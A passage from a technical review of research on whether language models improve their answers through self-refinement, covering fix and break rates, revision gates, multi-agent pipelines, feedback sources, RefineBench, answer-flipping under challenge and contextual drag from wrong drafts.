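The choice of stopping rule depends on whether the rates at which the model fixes wrong answers and breaks correct ones stay constant. If they do, accuracy moves in one direction, so if the first round helps, later rounds also help, by less each time, and the only reason to stop is to save compute. But if the fixable errors run out while the model keeps breaking correct answers, accuracy rises and then falls, and a fixed limit of one or two rounds keeps the early gains. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), the first repair brought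 the largest gain on HumanEval for all seven models tested, and repairs after the second added very little.

### Rewrite instructions and gates

A program can also avoid breaking some correct answers by not revising every answer. It can use a gate, which is a rule for deciding from the first answer whether to run a revision. The wording of the revision prompt can have a similar effect by making the model more or less likely to leave an answer unchanged.

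After the collapse on HumanEval, Prajapati and Mohite tested gentler prompts that did not force a rewrite. Their original prompt had told the model always to present a final function in a code block, so the model tended to rewrite working functions. The prompt used with the gate told the model to reply "CORRECT" unless it found a specific bug. All the variants started from the same first drafts.

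| Second call on HumanEval | Fixed | Broken | Skipped | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, forced rewrite | 4 | 51 | 0 | 66.5% |
| No gate, no forced rewrite | 2 | 0 | 0 | 96.3% |
| Gate, no forced rewrite | 0 | 0 | 163 | 95.1% |
| Gate, forced rewrite | 0 | 1 | 163 | 94.5% |

Removing the forced rewrite led to two fewer fixed answers but prevented all 51 broken answers. The prompt wording was the main problem, and the best variant had no gate.

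The gate was useless for detecting errors. It skipped the second call whenever the response contained a complete code block, which tests formatting rather than correctness. Only one program reached the second call. That program broke under the forced rewrite, so it must have been correct beforehand, which means the gate skipped all eight wrong programs. It kept accuracy at 95.1% by skipping refinement for every program but one.

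An earlier gate had failed in the opposite way. It treated phrases such as "I think" or "might be" as signs of uncertainty and flagged all 164 responses. Prajapati and Mohite attribute this to code comments containing such phrases. Elsewhere they describe this first version as ungated, but either way the second call ran on every program.

The formula does not support a universal accuracy threshold, such as the recommendation to use refinement below 85% and avoid it above 90%. The break-even accuracy was about 60% for the forced rewrite on HumanEval and about 97% for the second call on GSM8K, although one more broken answer would have lowered the GSM8K figure to 94%. Anyone choosing a threshold needs to measure how often refinement fixes and breaks answers on a sample of their own task.

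Prompts that make a model more critical usually raise both rates. Yang and colleagues showed this in 2024 with Llama3-8B on GSM8K, MMLU and BoolQ. The last column below is *f*/(*f* + *b*), calculated from their averages over the three tasks.

| Revision prompt | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages confidence in the answer | 14.6% | 3.8% | 79% |
| Asks the question again | 29.3% | 9.1% | 76% |
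| Asks for errors | 48.7% | 32.2% | 60% |

The prompt that asked the model to find errors fixed the most answers, but it was still the worst choice for a model that already answers 70% of questions correctly. Zhang found something similar when testing five prompts on 11 models with BoolQ. All five prompts lowered average accuracy, with the neutral one lowering it the least. Stronger encouragement to switch answers increased the number of broken answers more than the number of fixed ones.

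At the opposite extreme, a prompt can be so cautious that the round has no effect. Zhang told OLMo-3-7B, acting as a verifier on GSM8K, to keep its answer unless it found a concrete contradiction. The same 533 answers were correct before and after the round, so the second call added expense without fixing or breaking any answers.

A better gate would predict which answers a revision is likely to fix. Zhang trained simple classifiers to do this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence in it. The results varied a great deal:

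| Model and task | No revision | Always revise | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, judging causal claims | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate kept many useful revisions and blocked many harmful ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it added only 0.6 points to the gain from always revising, so it would have looked far more useful than it was if compared only with the unrevised answers. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, it blocked revisions that would have gained more than 27 points overall. These results are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm for every model that the test questions were separate from those used to build the gate.

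When a loop relies on tests the model wrote itself, a program can filter the tests instead of the answers. *ExeCRE* (2026) discards tests generated from reference programs with a reliability score below 0.95, so that faulty tests don't trigger rewrites of working code. Accuracy did not dip in the early rounds with either GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Comparison with a five-role pipeline

Prajapati and Mohite mainly set out to compare self-refinement with a role pipeline called Parishad. One agent turns the question into a specification, a second plans the work, a third produces a solution, a fourth checks it, and a fifth reads everything and writes the final answer. All five ran on Qwen2.5-7B. In one version the agents exchanged messages in JSON, a structured data format, and in the other they wrote plain text.

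| Method | Calls | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Direct" prompt | 1 | 75.0% | 96.3% |
| First call of self-refinement | 1 | 85.4% | 95.1% |
| Self-refinement, original version | 2 | 86.2% | 66.5% |
| Five roles, JSON | 5 | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| Five roles, plain text | 5 | 82.0% | 81.7% |

Prajapati and Mohite conclude that two calls beat five agents on maths, and that self-refinement raised accuracy by 11.2 points over direct prompting. The second call, which does the refining, added 0.8 of those points. The other 10.4 are the difference between two single-call prompts, the direct prompt and the self-refining method's first call, which scored 85.4% before any refinement.

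Some difference between the two prompts evidently affected the results. The direct prompt asked the model to solve the problem step by step, and its answers averaged 295 tokens, compared with 376 for the first call of self-refinement. Longer reasoning may explain some of the gap in results, and so may formatting, since a program extracted each answer by looking for a number in the text.

The single call also beat the plain-text pipeline, by 3.4 points, so the maths results would fit the claim that one call beats five agents just as well. With 500 questions, neither that gap nor the 4.2-point gap between self-refinement and the pipeline is clearly larger than chance would produce, if we treat the runs as independent samples. The difference in token use is much more certain, as the pipeline used 7.4 times as many tokens as self-refinement on GSM8K. These appear to be output tokens, since a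 39-token second call cannot include the draft it was checking.

On HumanEval, the original self-refinement loop scored 15 points lower than the plain-text pipeline. The repaired versions easily beat the pipeline, but Prajapati and Mohite designed them after seeing the original fail on the same 164 problems. The best repaired version scored 96.3%, the same as one call with the direct prompt. For this model on these tasks, the evidence favours a single call with a good prompt over both self-refinement and the multi-agent team.

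The poor JSON results are weak evidence about teamwork in general. Prajapati and Mohite estimate that the model produced malformed JSON 30–40% of the time, and the program passed the raw fragments to the next agent. The plain-text version scored 37 points higher on GSM8K. They attribute this gain to the format alone, but they also rewrote the role prompts, and average token use fell from 8,688 to 3,098. They also tested the JSON version on smaller samples of 200 maths problems and 50 programming problems.

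Counting the answers fixed and broken at each step could have shown where the plain-text pipeline lost accuracy, but the study did not report how often the third agent's solution was correct. Low accuracy at that step would point to a bad specification or plan. High accuracy there, followed by lower accuracy in the final answers, would mean that the checker and the judge were breaking correct solutions, much as the forced rewrite did.

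A fairer test of refinement starts every method from the same draft, so that a gain from a better first prompt is not mistaken for a gain from revision. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) ran this test with seven models on three Python benchmarks. One round of Self-Debug, in which a model debugs its own code, improved the score in 16 of the 21 model-benchmark pairs and left it unchanged in the other five.

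The study also departed from Parishad's intended design. The software's page, by the same two authors, describes a council of models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, in which the checker uses "deterministic tools". The study ran every role on one 7B model, which makes the comparison with self-refinement cleaner but removes the differences between models that the design was meant to exploit.

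## Finding errors alone and with outside feedback

A round of self-refinement helps when the model can tell its wrong drafts from its correct ones. Many researchers think models are worse at this judgement than at repairing an error they know about, which would make the critique the bottleneck of the loop. The evidence from maths and logic largely supports this view. On essays and legal questions, the more basic difficulty is that models don't know what the marker will look for.

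Researchers test the idea by varying the source of feedback on the draft. In intrinsic self-correction, the model receives no outside feedback. External feedback can come from a test run, a calculator, a search engine, a person or an answer key, and Huang and colleagues also include feedback from other models. Their definition is generous for a homogeneous team, because a critic agent running on the same model without tools can offer only another reading of the draft.

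### Self-correction without the answer key

Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 whether earlier gains had come from the models or from the answer key. In their loop, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. They used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and 100 HotPotQA questions without the relevant passages. In one version, the program compared each answer with the key and stopped once the answer was correct, as in RCI. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

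| Model and benchmark | First answer | With the key | Alone, one round | Alone, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

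With the key, every score rose. Without it, no score rose above that of the first answer, and most fell.

Some of the gains with the answer key require no ability to review answers. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a wrong first answer leaves four others. A program that guessed among those four without repeats would find the right one within two guesses half the time. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, it would reach 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that the model reached by reviewing its answers. Starting from GPT-4's 82.0%, it would reach 91.0%, above the 85.5% that GPT-4 reached by reviewing its answers.

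The prompt probably contributed to GPT-3.5's large drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, because it told the model to find problems with its answer. The wrong options often have some connection to the question, so a model looking for a problem can easily find a reason to switch. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When told to find problems, it wrote that it had made a mistake and replaced the $75 with a wrong total.

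Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral prompts on two other models. Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when it was told that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. When it was told only to verify the answer, its accuracy fell to 58.0% after one round and 41.5% after two. GPT-4 Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% with the verifying prompt, a difference of one question out of 200. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the model and the wording, but none of the prompts produced a gain.

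### Extra responses and a fuller first prompt

Debate might avoid the problem, since each agent reads criticism it did not write. Huang and colleagues repeated Du and colleagues' debate experiment with three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo and the same prompts, but used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions instead of 100. The model scored 76.7% when it gave a single answer to each question.

| Responses per question | Debate | Self-consistency |
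|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Du and colleagues had compared debate with a vote over three answers, one per agent. Debate still slightly beats that baseline, but it loses to a vote over as many responses as the debate uses. The second round of debate added nothing, while three more votes added 2.9 points.

The debate does worse against independent sampling when the two are matched on input and output tokens instead of responses. If questions and answers are equally long, as assumed earlier, the six-response debate uses as many tokens as nine independent samples, so it is fairer to compare the debate's 83.2% with 88.2% for the samples.

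Huang and colleagues conclude that this kind of debate is another way of reaching agreement among several samples. The agents do not know which answer is correct, and reading one another's reasoning evidently did not help them identify it any better than a simple count of their answers did.

Huang and colleagues also found that a missing instruction explained one of Self-Refine's larger gains. In the task of writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts, the drafting prompt did not clearly require all of them. The model then had to identify the missing concepts in response to the criticising prompt. They added an explicit instruction to the drafting prompt to include every concept, and measured the share of concepts covered.

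| First prompt | One call | Self-Refine, seven calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original, figures from Madaan and colleagues | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, repeated with gpt-3.5-turbo | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| States that every concept must appear | 81.8 | 75.1 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt improved coverage more than six extra calls did. With the better prompt, refinement made the text worse. A refinement loop can still be useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask for. But to measure the value of criticism, researchers have to give the model the same instructions for the first draft as for the critique.

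### Locating an error and repairing it

Accuracy after a round of self-refinement depends on how well the model finds errors and how well it fixes them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues measured the two separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. For the first four tasks, at least three people read each chain and marked the first wrong step. A program did most of the marking for the brackets.

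In one chain of thought, PaLM 2 has to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. The first three steps are correct, but the fourth leaves out "hypochlorite". The final answer includes the word again and is correct. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such errors were.

The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five, identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of chains. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored at most 14.8%, and PaLM 2, reading its own chains, 24.7%. More careful checking did not reliably help. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, its score rose from 65% to 91% on the swapped-objects task but fell from 68% to 10% on logical deduction. More elaborate checking also produced more false alarms on error-free chains, possibly because each extra check gave the model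 another chance to report an error.

Tyen and colleagues then gave the program the location of the error. The program cut the chain just before the wrong step and had PaLM 2 write a different step and continue from there, with no critique in the prompt. As a control, the program also restarted chains from a step chosen at random.

| Task | Fixed, true location | Broken, true location | Fixed, random step | Broken, random step |
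|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

On every task, restarting from the true location of the error fixed wrong answers at a much higher rate than restarting from a random location, so knowing where the error is helps. The claim that models "can correct" their errors is still generous, because between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the program restarted from the right place. However, the method allowed only one restart, so it could not go back and fix a new error made after that.

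The correct answers that became wrong came from chains that contained an error but still reached the correct answer, like the one about "hypochlorite". Most tasks had only 45 chains with correct answers, so a rate of 6.7% means that three of them became wrong. If the rates for tracking objects hold elsewhere, restarts raise accuracy only when the starting accuracy is below about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% would drop to 92.8%.

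They also simulated error detectors of different quality. On most tasks, the fix rate exceeded the break rate once the detector located 60–70% of errors correctly. GPT-4's overall score of 52.9% is below that range, although its best prompt reached it on two of the five tasks. They also trained a small classifier to locate errors. It did better than prompting PaLM 2 on four tasks but never exceeded 38%.

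A model can fail to correct its answer even after an accurate critique, because it still has to be able to produce the right one. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites *Feedback Friction* (Jiang et al., 2025), in which models kept wrong answers despite targeted critiques written with access to the correct answers.

### RefineBench: revising with and without the marking scheme

Most of this evidence comes from questions with one right answer, but people often want revisions of less definite work. About a tenth of 159,134 real ChatGPT queries in one dataset asked for some kind of refinement. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks without a single right answer among its 1,000 problems, which cover 11 domains. The problems come from sources such as the California bar exam, essay questions from South Korean universities and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard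 expert questions.

Each problem has a checklist with an average of ten yes-or-no items. Some source problems came with marking criteria. For most problems, language models wrote the checklist from a reference answer, and the researchers then edited it. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every item.

Lee and colleagues tested 34 models over five turns, which allowed a first answer and up to four revisions. In the self-refinement condition, the model received its previous answer and decided whether to revise it or stop. In the guided condition, the program listed the checklist items the answer had missed.

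| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, alone | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

When the models revised without outside feedback, their pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score and gained 1.8 points, or 18 problems out of 1,000. Over the same turns, the average share of checklist items it satisfied fell from 72.5% to 71.4%, because it got a few more answers completely right but made others slightly worse.

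Guidance raised scores enormously, but the feedback listed every checklist item the model had missed, and the same checklist was used to score the revision. An item drawn from a reference answer may also give away part of the solution. The guided scores therefore show how well a model can satisfy explicit demands. Ordinary users' comments would rarely be so complete.

The scores are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and experts agreed with it on 90% of a sample of 100 judgements. GPT-4.1 passed nearly all of Claude Opus 4.1's answers (98.4%), but human markers would probably pass fewer.

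A further experiment separated the effect of knowing the criteria from the effect of knowing which ones the answer had missed. The program showed two models the complete checklist when they revised, without marking the failed items. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B from 4.7% to 48.2%. For Gemini, seeing the criteria added 44.5 points over revising alone, and being told which items it had missed added another 18.9.

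Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that models can refine but cannot identify what to fix. That is true in a sense, but most of the gain came from learning what the answers would be marked on. Once Gemini had the checklist, it could find and fix many of its own omissions. The first prompt in RefineBench left out the checklist, much as the first prompt in the concepts task left out a requirement. A single call with the checklist in the prompt would show how much of the 44.5 points requires revision.

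In another condition, the program gave feedback on only half the checklist items. Models generally fixed the problems that the feedback mentioned but made little progress on the rest, so specific feedback evidently did not prompt them to look for other errors.

The guided results also vary more between models than the paper's summary suggests. Of the eight open models with at least 70 billion parameters, only DeepSeek-R1 passed 90%, although the summary describes large open models as reaching near-perfect scores. Llama-3.1-405B reached 64.9%, less than the 70-billion-parameter version. The benchmark can't fully explain these differences, because each model started from its own draft and received feedback on different failures. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* points out that a cleaner comparison of how models use feedback would give them the same draft and comments.

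### Which tasks gain

A model only has to compare its text with a list to notice a missing keyword, or read an error message to notice a failing test. But a wrong step in a proof may look just like a correct one, so the model has to redo the reasoning to find it. If a gap in its knowledge produced the step, the same gap will affect the check.

Finding a solution to a long SAT formula can be very hard, but checking one takes only a short calculation per condition. The check also helps correct a wrong answer. Suppose a formula requires that *A* or *B* is true, that *A* is false or *C* is true, and that *B* or *C* is false. If a draft sets all three variables to true, substituting the values shows that only the third condition fails. This narrows the correction to *B* or *C*, and setting *B* to false satisfies all three conditions.

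Stav and colleagues found that revision removed about two thirds of the first-answer errors on SAT, averaged over five models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest, went from 97% to 100%. To look for the same pattern within BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it was to verify an answer to each task. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from revision (rank correlation 0.65), as did tasks that needed more reasoning (correlation 0.54). Tasks low on both, such as recommending a film, gained little or lost accuracy.

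These results are more favourable to intrinsic self-correction than those of 2023, but the strongest model made only small gains outside SAT. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 84.0% to 85.1%. Revision changed 4.0% of all answers from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model may already correct itself while reasoning towards its first answer. They compared revision only with a single answer, so some of the gains might come from using the extra call to attempt the problem again.

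One of their larger gains may not come from finding errors. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%. It changed 63% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 17% of its wrong answers. If the questions have about five options, random guessing would score about 20%. The model's first answers scored below that, so dropping them and picking others almost arbitrarily would produce a similar pattern.

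Small models can also appear to correct an answer by putting it in the format that the marking program expects. An answer that was already right but that the program couldn't read then counts as a fixed error. The full title of *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that such format repair "can masquerade as self-correction".

Self-refinement often helps on tasks about tone and bias because the revision prompt supplies a simple rule. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested Mistral-7B on questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two people is forgetful when the text gives no evidence. The correct answer is always that nobody can tell. Instructions not to rely on stereotypes raised accuracy on questions about age from 58.6% to 87.0% over five rounds. Comments from a larger model, which did not include an answer,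 raised it to 98.8%.

Liu and colleagues call the first method intrinsic because it uses no outside comments on the answer. But the instruction points the model towards the one answer that is always right, and the first prompt did not include that instruction. As in the concepts task, part of the gain probably comes from a clearer instruction.

Differences between the domains of RefineBench fit this account only partly. Revising without outside feedback raised Claude Opus 4.1's law score by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0, while most models' scores barely changed in science and maths. A bar exam answer has to cover many separate issues, with 13.4 checklist items on average, so a revision might add a missing issue without changing the rest. But GPT-5 refined poorly in law and well in maths. Claude's gain also represents only about 11 more of the 142 law problems passed.

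Maths competitions are another partial exception. Lee and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 refined its answers effectively on AIME-24, the 2024 problems of an American school competition, although it gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench. AIME-24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that refinement works on AIME-24 because the model already solves many of the problems but still has room to improve, whereas it has almost nothing left to fix on MATH-500. Whether refinement helps therefore depends on how hard the task is for the model as well as how easy the answer is to check.

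### Keeping wrong answers and abandoning correct ones

A model judging its own draft can approve a bad one, as ChatGPT did in most of its maths critiques for Self-Refine, or reject a good one.

A model may approve its own work partly because it is biased towards it. Tyen and colleagues expected this bias when PaLM 2 judged its own chains of thought, but they did not measure it. PaLM 2's low score on those chains could come from this bias or from being weak at finding errors in general. Using a different model as the critic might help if the cause is bias, but if the cause is general weakness, that model would need to be better at finding errors.

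Such a preference would seriously handicap self-refinement, because a model that overrates its draft is less likely to change it. Even the strongest recent models produce work that needs changing. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later test of six models, none of which met Epoch's standard for its employees.

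DeepSeek-R1's results on RefineBench show that a model's review of its own answer can be superficial. Its reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first turn. On a probability problem about throwing balls into boxes, it tried several approaches in its first answer. By the third turn, it mostly checked that the existing solution was consistent and concluded that nothing needed changing. Across the benchmark, however, it did make changes, many of them harmful. Between the second and third turns, 19.1% of all checklist items went from satisfied to unsatisfied, while 8.1% went from unsatisfied to satisfied.

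A model can improve a text without being able to tell which version is better. Liu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B two texts from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity. A loop that ends by asking the model to choose its best draft could therefore lose some of the improvement.

Models can also make the opposite error, rejecting a correct answer, when someone questions them. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran what they called the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models answered classification questions and then had every answer challenged, right or wrong. The challenge contained no information about the question, so it gave the models no new reason to change their answers. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by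 an average of 17 points.

The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. A claim that a teacher had called the answer wrong lowered it by about as much. The prompt that told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answers, like these challenges, implies that the answer is wrong.

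All ten models date from 2023, and a limit of 200 tokens per response left them little room to reason. Newer models with long chains of thought may keep correct answers more often. The experiment also included only tasks on which a model clearly beat random guessing, so there were often more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its correct ones, so the switching was not entirely random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its correct ones. But about 88% of its initial answers were correct. At these average rates, it would change about nine correct answers and between three and four wrong ones per hundred questions, so its accuracy would fall even if every changed wrong answer became right.

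## How a draft influences its own revision

When a model revises a draft, its prompt contains that draft, and it can follow the draft's reasoning and make a similar mistake. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues call this tendency contextual drag (*Contextual Drag*, 2026). It is a separate problem from the difficulty of finding errors, because it can persist after the model has recognised that the draft is wrong.

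### Answering after a wrong draft

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four competition maths sets, science questions, a revised MMLU, reasoning about code, and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. To save money, they ran the three proprietary models only on the maths. For each task, the three best open models supplied the drafts. The researchers kept only problems on which those models produced at least two correct and two wrong answers, which left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME-24.

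Each model answered every problem 16 times from scratch, 16 times with one wrong draft in the prompt, and 16 times with two. The prompts with drafts told the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict on it and write a complete solution, reusing any sound ideas. These are some of the AIME-24 scores:

| Model | From scratch | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
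| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |

When a model is given one wrong draft per problem, its score is the share of those drafts it fixes. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, fixed 17.5% of the wrong drafts but solved 51.9% of the same problems without a draft. GPT-5's score dropped by 0.6 points, or one answer out of 160, but on another competition it fell from 91.1% to 84.8%. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points on the maths tasks.

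GPT-OSS-20B's large drop needs two qualifications. First, the model supplied none of the drafts, so it was always given another model's work. Its result therefore applies as much to a team, where debaters can mislead one another, as to self-refinement. Second, the instruction to check the draft caused much of the drop. Without it, the model scored 41.3% with a wrong draft, a drop of 11 points instead of 34. The instruction helped other models, however. On the science questions, Nemotron-32B scored 49.4% with it and 39.4% without it.

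A draft also makes the prompt longer, which can lower accuracy by itself. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, separated the effect of errors from the effect of length using an agent doing chores in a simulated house. They paused Qwen3-8B partway through a task and added either failed actions with their error messages or neutral text with the same number of tokens. One failed action lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 points, while the matching neutral text lowered it by 0.9 to 2.3. Three failed actions lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8 points, and the matching neutral text by 5.6 to 5.9. Errors therefore lowered success more than length alone did, but with three failed actions, length accounted for about two thirds of the loss.

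Cheng and colleagues did not include neutral text for comparison. But a longer prompt can't explain their whole result, because correct drafts also lengthen the prompt and they generally raised accuracy.

Two other papers found that models repeat the specific mistakes already in their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested agents that run on small models. After a tool call failed, the model's most likely next action was often the same call, although that call had never been the most likely action before the failure. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in a conversation as if the model had given them earlier. They tested seven small open models on multiple-choice science questions. After two copies of a wrong answer, 45% to 87% of the models' errors were that same answer, and after ten copies, 75% to 99% were. Choosing at random among the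 three wrong options would give 33%.

Ten identical mistakes in a row is a harsher test than most refinement loops, but Nam and colleagues also found that earlier text makes later text less varied even without errors. When Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same open-ended question 50 times, it gave an average of 49 different replies. With five copies of one of its earlier replies in the context, it gave about eight different replies. A model asked to improve an essay may therefore produce something closer to the first version than a new attempt would be.

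### Copied structure in the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four whole numbers between 1 and 13 with the four arithmetic operations, using each number once. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the operations as branching points. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change adds, deletes or relabels one point.

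Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the draft is (1 + 2) × 3 × 4, which makes 36. Changing the first multiplication to an addition gives (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 = 24, so this solution is one change away from the draft. Another solution, (1 + 3) × (2 + 4), groups the numbers differently, so reaching it from the draft takes several changes.

Cheng and colleagues found that solutions the models wrote after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch. This was still true when the researchers removed the instruction allowing the models to reuse sound ideas, so the models were not just following that instruction.

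A revision can stay close to its draft and still be correct, like the one-change solution above. But accuracy also fell, from 78.5% to 43.4% for Qwen3-32B, which suggests that the models often kept the part that needed to change.

### When the model knows the draft is wrong

Cheng and colleagues used a prompt that repeatedly labelled the draft "INCORRECT" and told the model not to copy its answer. This would remove contextual drag if the drag came only from failing to notice errors.

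Labelling the draft as wrong made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B on AIME-24, where it scored 17.5% again. With the label, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 43.8% to 25.0%, while Nemotron-32B rose from 67.5% to 76.9%, still below the 83.8% it scored with no draft. On the MMLU questions, five of the six models tested did better with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft, probably partly because the label rules out one of the four options.

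The researchers also looked at the responses in which a model had recognised on its own that the draft was wrong. In these cases Nemotron-7B scored 83.1% on the 2025 AIME problems, against 67.8% from scratch, but GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5% on AIME-24, against 51.9% from scratch. Selecting these responses should raise the scores, since a model is more likely to spot an error in a problem it can solve. GPT-OSS-20B evidently had trouble both recognising that a draft was wrong and correcting it.

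### Repeated rounds and two remedies

Cheng and colleagues then ran GPT-OSS-20B in a loop, where each answer, right or wrong, became the draft for the next. The model's accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent samples kept improving.

On AIME-24, GPT-OSS-20B finished with the correct answer 73.1% of the time when given a correct draft, a break rate of 26.9%, and it fixed 17.5% of incorrect drafts. From a starting accuracy of 51.9%, these rates would lower accuracy to about 46% after one round and towards 39% with further rounds. These estimates are rough because other models wrote the drafts.

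One remedy is to clean up the draft before the model uses it. In the rewriting version, the model revises the draft, then solves the problem with the revised draft in the prompt. In the filtering version, the model writes a plan without seeing the draft, keeps only the draft's steps that are correct and fit the plan, and then solves the problem. Neither version tells the model to give a verdict first, so the table compares them with a wrong draft given without that instruction. All scores are for GPT-OSS-20B.

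| Task | From scratch | Wrong draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-24 | 51.9% | 41.3% | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition maths) | 58.6% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| MMLU, revised | 58.9% | 25.5% | 35.5% | 55.3% |
| Game of 24 | 78.3% | 39.8% | 56.9% | 75.2% |

Both versions helped on every task in the table, and on AIME-24 they removed the loss completely. But rewriting takes two calls and filtering takes three, while an answer from scratch takes one and usually scores about as well or better. If a program can detect that a draft is wrong, it should probably discard the draft. Adnan and Kuhn tested a version of this for debugging, called a fresh start. After a set number of failed repairs, the program clears the conversation and gives the model only the original problem, within the same limit of six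 attempts. But without tests or an answer key, a program can't identify which drafts to discard, and discarding a correct one wastes useful work.

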